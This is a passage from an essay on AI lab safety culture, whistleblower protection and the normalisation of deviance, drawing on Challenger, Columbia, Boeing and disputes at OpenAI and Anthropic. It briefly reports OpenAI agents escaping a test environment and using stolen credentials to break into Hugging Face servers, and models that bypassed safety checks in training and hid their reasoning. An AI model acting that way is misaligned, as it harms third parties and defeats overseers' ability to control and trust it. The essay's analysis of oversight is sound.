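These terms were milder than OpenAI's, because an employee who refused them lost only severance that Anthropic had not yet paid. But Anthropic, too, began removing them only after OpenAI's contracts became a scandal. Its promise not to enforce the old terms covered safety concerns, which leaves some doubt about whether former employees can make other kinds of criticism. Non-disparagement terms are routine in American severance agreements, and a founder who uses a lawyer's standard documents may adopt one without noticing. A founder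 can catch this by reading the exit papers before the first employee leaves.

### The dismissals and resignations of 2026

Two years later, lab employees were speaking much more openly. 10News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation from OpenAI in a guest essay in The New York Times. Later that year, several disputes tested how the labs treated people who raised concerns.

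#### Jacob Coxon at Anthropic

Coxon, who worked on the first stage of training models, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on 8 September. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing to build superintelligence. The announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Mills.

His criticism was narrower than the headlines suggested. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. He thought the safety work at both companies was real but inadequate, and that private companies should not be making such decisions alone (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

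Some of Coxon's former colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that other colleagues called Coxon's posts "broadly accurate" and that Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The resignation also prompted a flood of messages inside the company, according to *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (Egypt Independent, 2026).

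At most companies, a senior manager who publicly endorsed such an attack would expect trouble. Hubinger's post is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's staff felt free to discuss the dangers of AI in general. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of criticism, because Coxon did not accuse anyone of hiding anything and Anthropic's leaders already said that AI was dangerous. The treatment of an employee who revealed an incident the company had concealed would be a much harder test of the norm.

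A chief executive can also discourage staff from reporting problems by agreeing with a warning and then carrying on as before, because staff may conclude that speaking up is safe but useless. Amodei did call for the whole industry to slow down that month, though it is hard to know how much Coxon influenced him.

Not all critics wanted more caution. In December, EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* reported on a letter from Shaya Zarkesh to former colleagues at Anthropic. Zarkesh praised the company's research and Amodei's concern as a leader, but argued that Anthropic's hostility to competitors could make the field less safe, and regretted being "far too cynical" about Altman. Staff at a close-knit company may find such dissent harder to hear than a warning that fits what they already believe.

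#### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. In early October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's own investigation of the incident, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

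OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information in breach of its procedures. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations, but did not publish the details. A week later, it called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

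The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, which they also published, and in separate posts:

- Korbak said that the company told him, verbally but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said the company told her that she had opened an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, she said, and its IT staff had not completed her request to remove it. According to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, she described opening the email as an accident and said she reported it within minutes.
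- Balesni, who had worked with other companies on keeping AI reasoning open to monitoring, said OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. The letter adds that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

They also denied leaking concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information.

Outsiders cannot settle who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers have an interest in their own version. Both accounts may be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule and be singled out for punishment because managers dislike their ties to an outside evaluator. To find out whether that happened, an investigator would need to know whether OpenAI had dismissed other people who made similar mistakes but had no part in safety disputes. A lab also has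 good reasons to guard its secrets, and it could not function if any employee could decide alone what to send outside.

However, if staff cannot tell which conduct led to the dismissals, the careful ones will avoid everything that resembles it, including conversations that OpenAI wants them to have. According to the letter, talk about the dismissals was making current employees "afraid to speak". Wang warned staff in his post that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. OpenAI could have limited the uncertainty by telling staff in writing what they may share with an evaluator, and by letting an independent person examine the evidence and publish a conclusion. Employment lawyers usually advise companies to say as little as possible about a dismissal, which protects the company in court but leaves staff to guess the reasons for it.

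*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) argues that the episode shows how AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, and two co-authors add that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks. Altman responded that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman on 31 October to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI.

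#### David Robinson's resignation

Two days after news of the dismissals, David Robinson announced in an essay in The Atlantic that he had resigned from OpenAI. Robinson had worked there for three and a half years and had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and blamed culture rather than a missing rule.

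In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Robinson praised his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but thought that a company that "has thrived by trial and error" could no longer rely on that approach. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

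Robinson's essay deserves weight because he saw many launches from the inside and did not accuse anyone of bad faith. But it is one person's judgement, and whether a company is moving too fast is harder to check than whether it skipped a particular test. Under the exit terms OpenAI used until 2024, publishing such an essay could have put his vested shares at risk.

#### The sources who spoke to Axios

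In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Some said executives were out of touch with the scale of the risks, according to Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026). The sources also described models that bypassed safety checks to score higher in training, and models that hid their reasoning. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that withholding a model from release while continuing to develop it "doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility began in training.

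Two dozen people agreeing is better evidence than one resignation, but these may be the two dozen who were most worried, and readers cannot check what each of them saw. Their reasons for going to a journalist are also hard to determine. Perhaps they had warned their executives and been ignored, or the executives had listened and disagreed. Some may have wanted governments to act, which no internal channel could achieve. A board that read the article could find out by letting its own staff say anonymously whether they had raised the same concerns inside the company and what happened.

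### Choosing a reporting channel

Organisations usually offer staff more than one person to report to, because every recipient has a weakness.

| Who receives the report | Main advantage | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's manager | Knows the work and can act at once | May have caused the problem, or have a bonus riding on the deadline |
| An ethics officer or internal hotline | Gets round a bad manager | Often answers to the chief executive, who may be the problem |
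| A committee of the board | Can overrule the chief executive | Meets rarely and depends on managers for its facts |
| An outside lawyer or ombudsman | Has no career inside the organisation | The organisation pays, and can narrow the task or end the contract |
| A regulator | Can demand documents and impose penalties | May be slow or lack the expertise to judge the report |
| A journalist | Can create pressure when all else fails | May publish secrets, and the law gives the source little protection |

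Theranos shows that an employee can take a warning to a board member and still not be believed. Tyler Shultz, a young employee who doubted the company's test results, wrote to the chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, and then told his grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state who sat on the board. Few whistleblowers will have better access to a director, but his grandfather believed Holmes. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2016 that Tyler Shultz's parents had spent more than $400,000 on legal fees after the company accused him of revealing secrets. Erika Cheung, a colleague, wrote to the federal agency that regulates laboratories, and its inspectors found serious problems. A director who receives such a warning should therefore get the facts from someone the chief executive did not choose.

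#### Anonymity

Anonymous reports protect people less than they seem to. If only six engineers knew about a fault, a manager who reads an anonymous report about it knows that one of them probably wrote it, and may guess which one from the wording. The recipient can reduce this danger by investigating several teams at once or, if the fault isn't urgent, by waiting until more people know about it.

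Anonymity also makes false or vague reports harder to resolve, because nobody can ask the author what they meant. A system that lets the recipient and the author exchange messages without revealing the author's name solves most of this problem. Ideally, though, staff rarely need anonymity. If nearly all reports are anonymous, staff probably do not trust the people who read them.

#### Protection in law

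California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees of frontier AI labs who report safety problems. A lab may not punish covered employees, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act's safety rules. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate.

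Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and tell their directors and officers about reports at least every quarter. These updates are useful because they directly address the belief that reporting won't change anything.

However, the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That leaves out contractors and most other staff, although older Californian laws protect employees in general who report illegal conduct. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee worried about something smaller, such as a misleading claim to customers, would have to rely on other laws. SB 53 also doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators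 among the people to whom employees can make protected reports. So if OpenAI did dismiss Korbak over his conversations with METR, the law might not help him.

Even a good whistleblower law mostly helps after an employee has lost their job, found a lawyer and waited for a court. It is also hard to prove in court that someone got duller projects or less computing power because they complained. Rewards may do more to offset the money employees risk by reporting. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where such rewards are common, compared with 14% in other industries. But healthcare may differ in other ways, and no equivalent reward exists for reporting an AI model that is dangerous but legal.

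Founders can protect staff who report problems without waiting for the law to require it. The organisation can promise in writing never to cancel vested shares for criticism, state which outsiders staff may talk to and about what, and require a director to approve the dismissal of anyone who has reported a problem in the past year. The last rule might tempt a poor performer to file a report for protection, but the director can still approve the dismissal if there is good evidence of poor performance. The board should also test the reporting channel by submitting a harmless report and checking who reads it, how long the answer takes, and whether the chief executive hears about it first.

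## Holding to the norms under deadlines, growth and competition

A reporting channel achieves little if managers hear a warning and go ahead anyway. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning because of the cold. NASA launched it, and the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board.

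The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the launch decision for a 1996 book and concluded that the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe, because years of small decisions had taught them to see damage to the boosters as ordinary. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, meaning that people gradually accept departures from a safety standard because earlier departures did no visible harm. According to a 2005 summary of the book on PSNet, a US government website about patient safety, Vaughan looked beyond schedule pressure and also blamed the way knowledge stayed in separate parts of the organisation.

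### How NASA got used to damaged seals

Thiokol built each booster in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup. Hot gas was never supposed to reach either ring. In its 1986 report, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how NASA and Thiokol responded when gas did reach the rings.

| When | What engineers found | What managers did |
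|---|---|---|
| 1977–1979 | Joints opened under pressure instead of closing, and NASA engineers called the design unacceptable | Kept the basic design |
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a main ring on the second flight | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| 1982–1983 | The second ring might not work as a backup | Reclassified the joint as having no backup, then waived the rule that required one |
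| February 1984 | Gas had damaged the main rings in two joints | Accepted that later flights might have some erosion too |
| January 1985 | Soot had got past main rings after the coldest launch so far, at 53°F | Accepted Thiokol's view that this was "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April–July 1985 | A main ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had eroded too | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every flight |

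Most of these decisions had a technical argument behind them. In 1984, for example, Thiokol calculated that gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in the laboratory, so the safety margin seemed to be 0.005 inches. A year later, one ring lost nearly twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, blamed a leak test that had missed a bad seal. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that the damage should have cast doubt on the calculation.

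The leak test also caused damage, because the air pressure blew holes in the putty that protected the rings. As NASA raised the pressure, the share of flights with problems at the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Staff at NASA and Thiokol knew the test could damage the putty, but used the higher pressure to make sure the joints really passed.

The shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger were weak evidence that the damage was tolerable, though each landing seemed to confirm it. If each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 successes in a row would still happen about 38% of the time (0.96²⁴). Even with a 1 in 10 chance, they would happen 8% of the time. The earlier flights were even less useful for judging Challenger's last launch, because no shuttle had flown with its joints colder than 53°F.

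### The night before the launch

The forecast for launch morning was about 26°F. In 1985, Thiokol had tested how well a compressed O-ring stayed in contact with the metal as a gap opened. At 100°F it kept contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. On a conference call, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F.

Testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes what happened next. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. The engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson used sketches and photographs to argue their case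 until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then approved the launch.

Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night its engineers felt they had to show that the boosters would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," Lund testified. Brian Russell, another engineer, told Michigan Public (2026) that such proof is impossible. NASA had already delayed the launch five times, which made another delay harder to ask for.

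Delaying a launch can be sensible without proof that the rocket would fail. Suppose a month's delay would cost the invented rocket company $2 million, and losing a rocket would cost $100 million. The delay is worthwhile if it removes more than a 2% chance of losing the rocket. An engineer can often make a good case that the risk is that high with evidence that falls far short of proof. If people are on board, even a much smaller risk justifies waiting.

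The most senior shuttle managers never heard the argument, because Mulloy's boss, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to pass it on. They also did not know about the launch constraint or its six previous waivers. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

### What had and had not changed by 2003

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam came off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the shuttle's left wing. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares the two accidents in detail.

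After Challenger, NASA spent 32 months redesigning the booster joint before flying again and set up a safety office at its headquarters. But it never gave that office the direct authority over safety that the 1986 commission had recommended, and each space centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director. Managers gradually undid other reforms as they cut costs and handed work to contractors.

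The foam problem had developed much as the O-ring problem had. The design did not allow for such debris, yet foam had broken away from the same part of the tank on about 10% of the flights with usable pictures. NASA called these events "in-family", meaning within its experience. After a large piece hit a booster in October 2002, managers set a deadline for dealing with the problem, then postponed it twice, to a date after Columbia's flight.

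In 2003, engineers who worried about damage to Columbia's wing wanted the Defense Department to photograph it in orbit. Managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the pictures, which they could hardly do without seeing the damage. Safety staff attended the meetings but, according to the accident board, "simply listened and concurred". Nobody had thought to invite safety staff to the telephone conference before Challenger's launch in 1986.

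Before the Challenger accident, Thiokol's engineers had written increasingly alarmed memos about the O-rings, but the Columbia investigation board found no such record of growing concern about foam. A board of directors therefore cannot count on someone like Boisjoly to warn it that a standard has slipped. The engineers in 2003 also had two weeks instead of one evening, and many more people took part in the discussion, but the managers did not change their minds.

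*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA book, notes that Vaughan largely wrote the Columbia report's chapter comparing the accidents, so the report is not an independent test of her theory. The emails, budgets and schedules it cites are still good evidence even if the theory is wrong. Hindsight is a bigger problem, since shuttles came back with many faults and investigators knew which one to look for. NASA also grounded the shuttles, sometimes for months, over other faults such as bad wiring. It still held to its safety norm when a fault was new or obviously dangerous, but had stopped applying it to faults that everyone was used to.

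#### Schedules, budgets and questions

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board placed much of the blame on leaders, including those in the White House and Congress who had funded the shuttle. The programme's budget had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. NASA cut its safety staff, assuming contractors would take over the work, while telling employees how important safety was.

Headquarters had also fixed 19 February 2004 as the launch date for Node 2, part of the International Space Station. By December 2002 the schedule had no slack left, and staff were working evenings and weekends to meet it. The board thought this taught staff that the schedule mattered more than anything managers said about safety.

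Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing Columbia's last flight, was also due to manage the launch of the next one. Most of her questions about the foam concerned whether it would delay that launch. She called NASA's earlier justification for flying after losing foam "lousy", but the next step was for the person responsible to work on the issue before the next flight. If she had asked what it would take to find out whether the wing was damaged, engineers would have had a reason to press for photographs. Holding both jobs made her less likely to ask that, because the answer could have upset the schedule she had to keep.

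### Boeing before and after the merger

Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas, a smaller aircraft maker, in 1997. In the popular account, cost-cutting managers from McDonnell Douglas then took over and destroyed Boeing's engineer-led culture. One of those managers, Harry Stonecipher, became Boeing's chief executive. He told the Chicago Tribune in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing would be run like a business rather than a great engineering firm. Boeing had moved its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago in 2001, far from most of its aircraft engineers.

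When Airbus launched a more efficient rival in 2010, Boeing chose to update its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how larger engines changed the way the 737 MAX handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down. Boeing gave MCAS more power during development and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Kroll and colleagues recount that Boeing also argued that the system's success on a military tanker showed it was safe, although the two versions differed in important ways. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

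A US House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. This gave Boeing a strong reason to treat MCAS as a minor change. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, had delegated much of the safety approval work to Boeing's own employees, and 39% of those who answered a 2016 company survey reported undue pressure. FAA managers had also overruled their own engineers.

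The official findings about senior managers are more mixed. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. But US prosecutors said the misconduct was not pervasive and senior management had not facilitated it. Their statement was about the deception, not about whether executives were responsible for the schedule or the training promise.

Some of the same problems persisted after the crashes. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing's workers had not refitted four bolts. The following month, experts appointed by the FAA reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other staff on safety culture. In 2025 the US accident investigation board blamed the missing bolts on inadequate training, guidance and oversight of factory staff. That September, the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million, alleging among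 other things that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague, who held delegated authority, to approve a substandard 737 MAX in time for its delivery date.

These findings do not show that the merger destroyed Boeing's culture. No inquiry measured the culture before and after the merger, and competition from Airbus, pressure from shareholders and greater delegation by the FAA could all have had similar effects. The old Boeing had trouble with schedules too. It had to halt two assembly lines two months after the merger, mainly because of a rapid increase in output planned before it. Boeing's directors also chose to buy McDonnell Douglas and promote its managers, so they may already have wanted a more financially minded company. The merger probably contributed to the change, but a board will learn more from the training discount and the pressure on certification staff, because it can look for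 similar problems in its own company and remove them.

### Two promises that AI labs made

#### OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company aimed to solve the main technical problems in four years and promised the work 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date".

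OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of only the computing power the company had secured by then. Suppose that was 100 units. The team would get 20, or five a year if spread evenly over four years. If the company used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use each year, the team's share would fall from 5% to about 0.6% by the fourth year. These figures are invented, but any fixed promise becomes a smaller share of a fast-growing company's resources over time.

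Leike resigned in May 2024, shortly after Sutskever announced that he was leaving. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind", had sometimes struggled for computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests. OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work elsewhere in the company. Sam Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

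Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but several other people gave Fortune a similar account. OpenAI may have spent more on safety research in other teams. It never published a figure that would settle this, or said how it would measure the 20%, so outsiders could not tell when it had fallen behind. If the team's leaders had published every quarter how much computing power they received, OpenAI would have had to deliver the 20% or explain why it hadn't.

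#### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, set safety levels for increasingly dangerous models. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not meet the requirements for the next level, regardless of what competitors did.

Anthropic dropped that general promise in February 2026. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to TIME, Anthropic now promises to delay development only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In return, the company promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks, and to have outsiders review some of those reports.

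Anthropic gave several reasons. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to regulate, and one company could not meet some of the highest security requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors raced ahead. The argument is that less careful labs would set the pace if the careful ones stopped.

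Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR, who had read a draft, welcomed the added openness but warned TIME of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. Critics also objected that the promise was supposed to withstand competition. Anthropic had known in 2023 that it had competitors, and some employees may have joined because of the promise.

Changing a commitment openly can be honest and sensible. Keeping a rule that no longer reduces risk helps nobody, and a company that can never revise its rules will write only vague ones. Anthropic published its new policy and admitted that competition was one of the reasons, which is more honest than quietly dropping a promise. That doesn't settle whether the change was good for safety. The argument about careless competitors is plausible, but any lab can use it at any time, and a lab that never stops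 gives its competitors less reason to stop. Anthropic could have kept a narrower promise, such as never releasing a model that fails a named test, which would have been much less of a burden than halting all training.

An earlier revision is harder to defend. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its next level of security requirements so that they no longer covered some attacks by its own employees. The exception may have been reasonable, but making it so close to a launch gave staff grounds to suspect that the company was adjusting the standard to suit the model. However, Anthropic also applied the stricter safety level to Opus 4 as a precaution, before establishing that the model needed it.

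### Is the same thing happening in AI development?

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI labs share four features with the organisations behind past disasters: pressure to produce, false reassurance from past success, structures that keep safety information from reaching decision-makers, and weak independent oversight. They think labs could complete every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster. Labs are also young and have few established standards to compare themselves with, so common industry practice becomes the standard.

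The paper gives a useful list of things to look for, but it is weak evidence that the process is under way. Its three main cases, Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX, were all chosen from well-investigated failures. Many organisations have deadlines, secrets and friendly regulators without having a disaster, and the paper does not compare them with those that had one. To support its claim that labs have reversed the burden of proof, as NASA did, it cites general writing about AI races rather than records of launch decisions. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that one would also expect resignations and policy revisions at companies that are learning.

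One proposed way to tell whether a lab is learning or normalising deviance is to look at what prompts changes to its safety policy. The changes should follow new information about safety if the lab is learning, and competitive events if it is normalising deviance. Researchers could test this by coding every published revision and comparing its date with the dates of both kinds of event, much as other groups already score the frameworks themselves.

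Anthropic's 2026 revision fits both patterns, because the company cited both its competitors and what it had learned about testing. Unlike NASA's managers before Challenger, who had come to believe that the damage was safe, Anthropic said that the danger was real and that stopping alone would not reduce it. The revision was therefore a deliberate trade-off, which critics can see and dispute. Normalisation would be more likely later, if a series of alarming risk reports led to no change and staff stopped finding them alarming.

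### Making a norm harder to erode

Managers are in the worst position to choose a safety limit when a launch depends on it. The rocket company should write down in advance which test results would stop a launch and what evidence would allow it to go ahead. The criteria should also cover conditions outside past experience, since NASA had no agreed rules for an unusually cold morning. In those conditions, the company should wait by default until someone has shown that the launch is safe.

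One named person, with a named deputy, should have the power to stop a launch. This person should not manage the schedule or earn a bonus tied to it, and should report to the board. Only the board should be able to overrule a halt, and it should do so in writing. Everyone else may then leave safety to that person, so any employee should still be able to call a short pause while the person decides.

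Some exceptions are unavoidable, but a company should record each one in writing, with the reason, the names of those who approved and opposed it, and an expiry date. A second exception to the same rule should require approval from someone more senior, and after a third, the company should have to fix the problem or openly change the rule. Under this system, NASA's top managers would have learned about the launch constraint by the autumn of 1985. The records also help a growing company, where more and more staff join too late to know why a limit exists.

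Leaders should also say what they are willing to lose for safety, because staff who are told only that "safety comes first" have to guess. The rocket company's founder could tell staff and investors that the company will accept up to three months of safety delays a year, and keep enough cash to cover them. An engineer who asks for a two-week delay is then using time the company has already set aside. The company must not treat three months as a cap, because a fourth may be necessary. Competitors may take advantage of the wait, but if the founder cannot name any delay the company can afford, its plans depend on nothing going wrong.

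The cases suggest several signs that erosion has begun:

- The company moves a limit after a result has exceeded it, or changes a safety policy shortly before a launch that the old version would have delayed.
- Managers approve every request for an exception, and the same exception keeps returning.
- Staff give a recurring fault a milder name, or close the report on it without fixing the cause.
- The deadline for a repair keeps slipping while the launch date stays fixed.
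- People cite earlier launches as proof of safety, although the new product is more powerful or the conditions are different.
- Whoever wants to wait has to prove that something will go wrong.
- Safety staff attend the meetings but have not changed a decision for a year.

Any one of these can have an innocent explanation. For example, engineers sometimes learn that a limit was too strict, and then they should change it. To check, a director can ask what evidence supported the last three changes and whether it existed before the deadline became a problem.

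## Acting when a leader breaks the norms

A director who asks why a safety limit was changed may discover that the chief executive misled people to get it changed. This kind of breach is the hardest to deal with because staff take their idea of what is normal from the chief executive, who also controls most of the records an investigation would need and most of the careers it could affect. If nobody acts, staff learn that the norm applies only to junior people.

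A board usually has options besides dismissing a leader who breaks the norms. Suppose the chief executive of the invented rocket company told the board that an engine had passed tests it had failed. The directors could demand a written correction, have the head of testing report to them directly, or remove the chief executive's authority over launches. These steps are easier to reverse than a dismissal, but they work only if the leader stops hiding things.

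### Who can act

| Who | What they can do | What they need | What they could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Dismiss the leader or limit their powers | A majority, first-hand evidence and a successor | Their seats, and the organisation itself if staff and funders leave |
| Investors and other funders | Withhold money, replace directors, go public | Enough votes, or a company that needs their cash | The value of their stake, and their welcome among other founders |
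| Senior colleagues | Supply evidence, or agree to take over | Documents, and directors who can protect them | Their jobs and shares, if the leader survives |
| Other staff | Resign, or threaten to resign together | Numbers, and somewhere else to work | Pay, unsold shares and work they care about |
| Courts | Compel testimony, award damages, sometimes remove a leader | Someone with the right to sue, who sues in time | Little, though the person suing risks years of legal costs |

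Each of these groups depends on the others. A board may have the legal right to dismiss a chief executive, but it also needs senior colleagues to run the organisation immediately afterwards, and staff and funders who are willing to stay. OpenAI's directors learned this when they dismissed their chief executive in November 2023.

### The complaints about Sam Altman

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, had considered replacing Sam Altman as chief executive for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn testimony of October 2025, he was waiting until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". OpenAI began 2023 with nine directors. Three left during the year, after which Sutskever and the three independent directors together made up a majority. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer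 site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher.

The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document Murati had given Altman a year earlier, in which she complained about constant panic and changing priorities. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

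The directors also had their own complaints. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about safety processes. She also said he had lied to other directors to get her off the board after she published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he had thought the paper was close to obviously inappropriate for a director, and that he had at one point supported removing her. Toner therefore had a personal quarrel with Altman when she voted, which does not make her wrong but made it easier for his supporters to dismiss her complaints.

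A bigger weakness was that much of the memo was second-hand. One allegation, about why Altman had left his previous job, had passed from another executive to Murati and then to Sutskever, who did not check it with that executive. He also did not speak to several other people whose experiences he described. Asked why, he testified that it had not occurred to him and that he had fully believed Murati. He had named people the directors might want to interview but did not know whether anyone had followed up. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

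### Five days in November

On 16 November the four directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. The next day OpenAI announced that a board review had found that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the board to do its job. The directors gave no examples. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest funder, learned of the decision only minutes before the public. Greg Brockman lost his board seat and resigned as president the same day.

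Staff had to guess what Altman had done. McCauley later testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial. Publishing the evidence would have exposed Murati as a source, and Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team what part she had played. Murati wanted the board to make its decision look legitimate before she would stay on as interim chief executive. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind", because in Toner's view Murati's support would have made the decision legitimate.

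At a meeting that weekend, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Her reply was a defensible reading of the nonprofit's duties, since the directors owed their loyalty to humanity rather than to the company, but few things a director could say would have alarmed employees more. Sutskever also recalled that the board briefly discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI, until Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He opposed the merger and did not know which side had suggested it.

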